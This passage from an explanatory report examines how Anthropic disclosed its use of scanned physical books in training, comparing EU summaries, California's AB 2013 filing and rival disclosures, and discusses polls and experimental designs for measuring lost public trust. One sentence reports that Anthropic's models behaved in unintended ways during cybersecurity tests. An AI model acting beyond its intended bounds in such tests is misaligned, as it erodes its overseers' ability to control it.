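The Commission wrote that the summaries should help copyright owners exercise their rights, but they are less useful for books than for websites. A website owner may recognise a description of their site and can look for the crawler's name in their own records. A European novelist whose book was scanned in the United States will not find its title or ISBN in the summary.

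California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems released to the public since January 2022, including models that Anthropic trained while Project Panama was under way. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists twelve kinds of information that developers must post, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to overturn the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

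### What Anthropic has disclosed about books

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, a document written for the EU, Anthropic acknowledged using physical books. Under "other sources of data", the company wrote: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." The summary is dated 23 July, two days after 404 Media's article set off the summer's controversy. The model was also released on 23 July, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

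Anthropic disclosed nothing beyond that one sentence. It gave no number of books, titles, languages, suppliers or dates of purchase, and did not mention scanning or destruction. "Acquired" presumably means bought, but could also cover gifts. It is also unclear from the sentence whether the texts came from Project Panama, later purchases, or both.

Books may make up a small portion of Anthropic's training text, which the company put at more than 10 trillion tokens for Opus 5. If an average book is 100,000 tokens, a million books are 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. Books could still matter more than their share suggests, because Anthropic wanted them for the quality of their writing.

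The summary's template includes a question about how the company respects authors who have reserved their works from text and data mining. Anthropic's answer covers only its web crawler, which obeys websites' instructions "where appropriate" and does not bypass paywalls. Anthropic did not describe any check for a reservation printed in a book or declared by a publisher. It also gave no procedure for opting out a book that is already on sale second-hand, a problem European authors have argued about.

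The company's other statements are less direct:

- Anthropic's current notice on model training mentions "physical texts" as one example of "third party datasets". A reader would hardly guess from this that the company had bought the books itself and paid contractors to cut them up.
- On a help page about personal data, Anthropic lists four sources of training data, none of them printed books. Its second category, datasets from other businesses, might include the scans.
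- On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in September or October, without mentioning books. It refers to "public and private datasets".

Anthropic's California filing is even vaguer. Goodwin found that it named no specific dataset and disclosed only broad categories, such as public web content and non-public data from third parties. Johnston, writing before the Opus 5 summary came out, objected that the filing left out destructive book scanning, "at least one major source of data". He allowed that Anthropic could defend the omission by counting the scans as third-party data if another company had made them. Contractors did make them, and Anthropic's training notice classifies physical texts as third-party data. The filing may therefore be technically defensible, but it gave the public no information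 about the books.

The California filing is also hard to reconcile with the EU summary. Anthropic described its datasets in the filing as "comprising billions of tokens", but in the summary it reported more than 10 trillion for one model. The first statement is not strictly false, but it could lead a reader to assume a figure thousands of times too low. Johnston suspected that Claude had written the filing, because an AI detector classified all of it as machine-made and its title still contained the word "DRAFT". Detectors can be wrong, though the title does suggest haste.

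### How Anthropic compares with other developers

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin have graded the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method, which scores a summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. The lab's evaluation, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gave Anthropic 56% for transparency, a C, and 49% for usefulness, a D+. The evaluators complained that Anthropic described its data "only on a high level". The part covering synthetic data and other sources, including the physical texts, scored 51% for transparency and 41% for usefulness.

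Claude's transparency grades are ordinary for a large developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives OpenAI's recent models a C+ on one measure and a D+ on the other. Every Claude summary graded so far received a C or C+ on the first and a D+ on the second. Smaller developers have done far better. Pleias, a French company, received an A+ on both measures, so a developer can comply fully if it wants to. The lab found 80 summaries in all, but none for six older Claude models that it believes need one. It called that finding preliminary.

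The summaries were also hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the researchers found Anthropic's page only "accidentally" and had the same trouble with Google's and Mistral's. It credits Anthropic with publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, whereas Google covered a whole family in one document.

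Anthropic disclosed more about books than its closest rival. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) doesn't mention physical texts. Under other sources, it describes only material that OpenAI and its contractors created, such as examples of professional work. The omission doesn't show whether OpenAI uses physical books. It may use none, or it may get scans through the "partnerships" mentioned elsewhere in the summary. But an author who compared the two companies' documents would learn about physical books only from Anthropic's, and a company that saw the reaction to Project Panama might conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

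### Did the affair reduce public trust?

Johnston was not surprised that the public was reacting to AI companies "with a sense of distrust". The public mood in the United States is generally distrustful, but most survey questions are too broad to link that distrust to books.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll came out after more than two months of headlines about destroyed books, but people could think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or weapons without having heard of Project Panama. Zimubang had cited almost the same figure, 63%, in August. If the two polls are comparable, opinion barely changed between them.

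Outside the United States, national differences in attitudes toward AI predate the controversy. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed adults in Italy and South Korea by telephone between January and April 2025, before Alsup's ruling. About half of Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The Ipsos survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, again found more nervousness in Europe and more excitement in Asia. Italians were already wary before Il Post published its early article, so the 2026 results are not evidence that the article made them wary.

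Pew did not survey Romania. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, did, but its researchers also finished before the scanning became public. The study could serve as a baseline for measuring a change in Romania but cannot show one by itself.

The most relevant survey, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) in the United States over a year. xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, although the documented book scanning was Anthropic's. Google's Gemini gained six points. The public's main concerns were misinformation, job losses and data privacy. Trust in AI was rising outside the English-speaking developed world. These results don't suggest a worldwide collapse of trust over the destruction of books, though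 they could hide a smaller effect on Anthropic.

Trust has fallen more visibly in the book trade. Some dealers and publishers have become wary of bulk orders and want safeguards, which is better evidence of lost trust than a general poll. But they are a tiny part of the public, and much of their suspicion is directed at buyers nobody has identified.

### Why a trend cannot isolate one episode

If a poll had found that trust in Anthropic fell by five points between June and October 2026, the destruction of books would be only one possible cause. In the same period, the settlement over pirated books received final approval, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had behaved in unintended ways during cybersecurity tests. The company also raised its estimate of that kind of risk from very low to low in August, according to its Transparency Hub.

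A flat trend in national trust also doesn't show that the affair had no effect on those who followed it. If one adult in ten had heard about the scanning, and trust among them fell by ten points, the national figure would drop by one point. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably miss the change.

An experiment could separate the effect of secrecy on trust from the effect of destroying books. Researchers would ask a few thousand people to read a short description of an AI company that buys and scans books, then ask how far they trust it to act responsibly. Half would read that the company recycled the books, and half that it kept them intact. Within each half, some readers, chosen at random, would also see a sentence about internal secrecy. Because assignment is random, a difference in trust between the groups would come from the wording,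 apart from random error. Using an invented company would avoid misleading readers about Anthropic.

A design like this could also test Landymore's assumption that the destruction itself is what repels people. Trust might instead fall mainly when readers learn about the secrecy, or only when they learn about both. About 3,200 participants would give a good chance of detecting a five-point effect of either one. Detecting an interaction between the two would take many more.

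The experiment would measure how people react to a paragraph. To measure how trust changed in the summer of 2026, researchers would need a panel, a group of people who answered the same questions before and after 21 July. They could compare the change in trust for Anthropic and for another developer. If trust fell by six points for Anthropic and three for the other company, the extra three points would be a first estimate of the drop specific to Anthropic. The cybersecurity incidents were also specific to Anthropic, so researchers would then check whether the drop was concentrated among people who had heard about the books.

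Even that estimate could be too low. Many headlines blamed "AI companies" in general, so the story may have reduced trust in the comparison company as well. Differences in timing between countries would help a little. Italian coverage began months before any traceable report in Romania or South Korea, so a panel survey in all three countries could show whether trust changed earlier in Italy. But Il Post's article was mild and probably reached too few people for a national survey to detect an effect.
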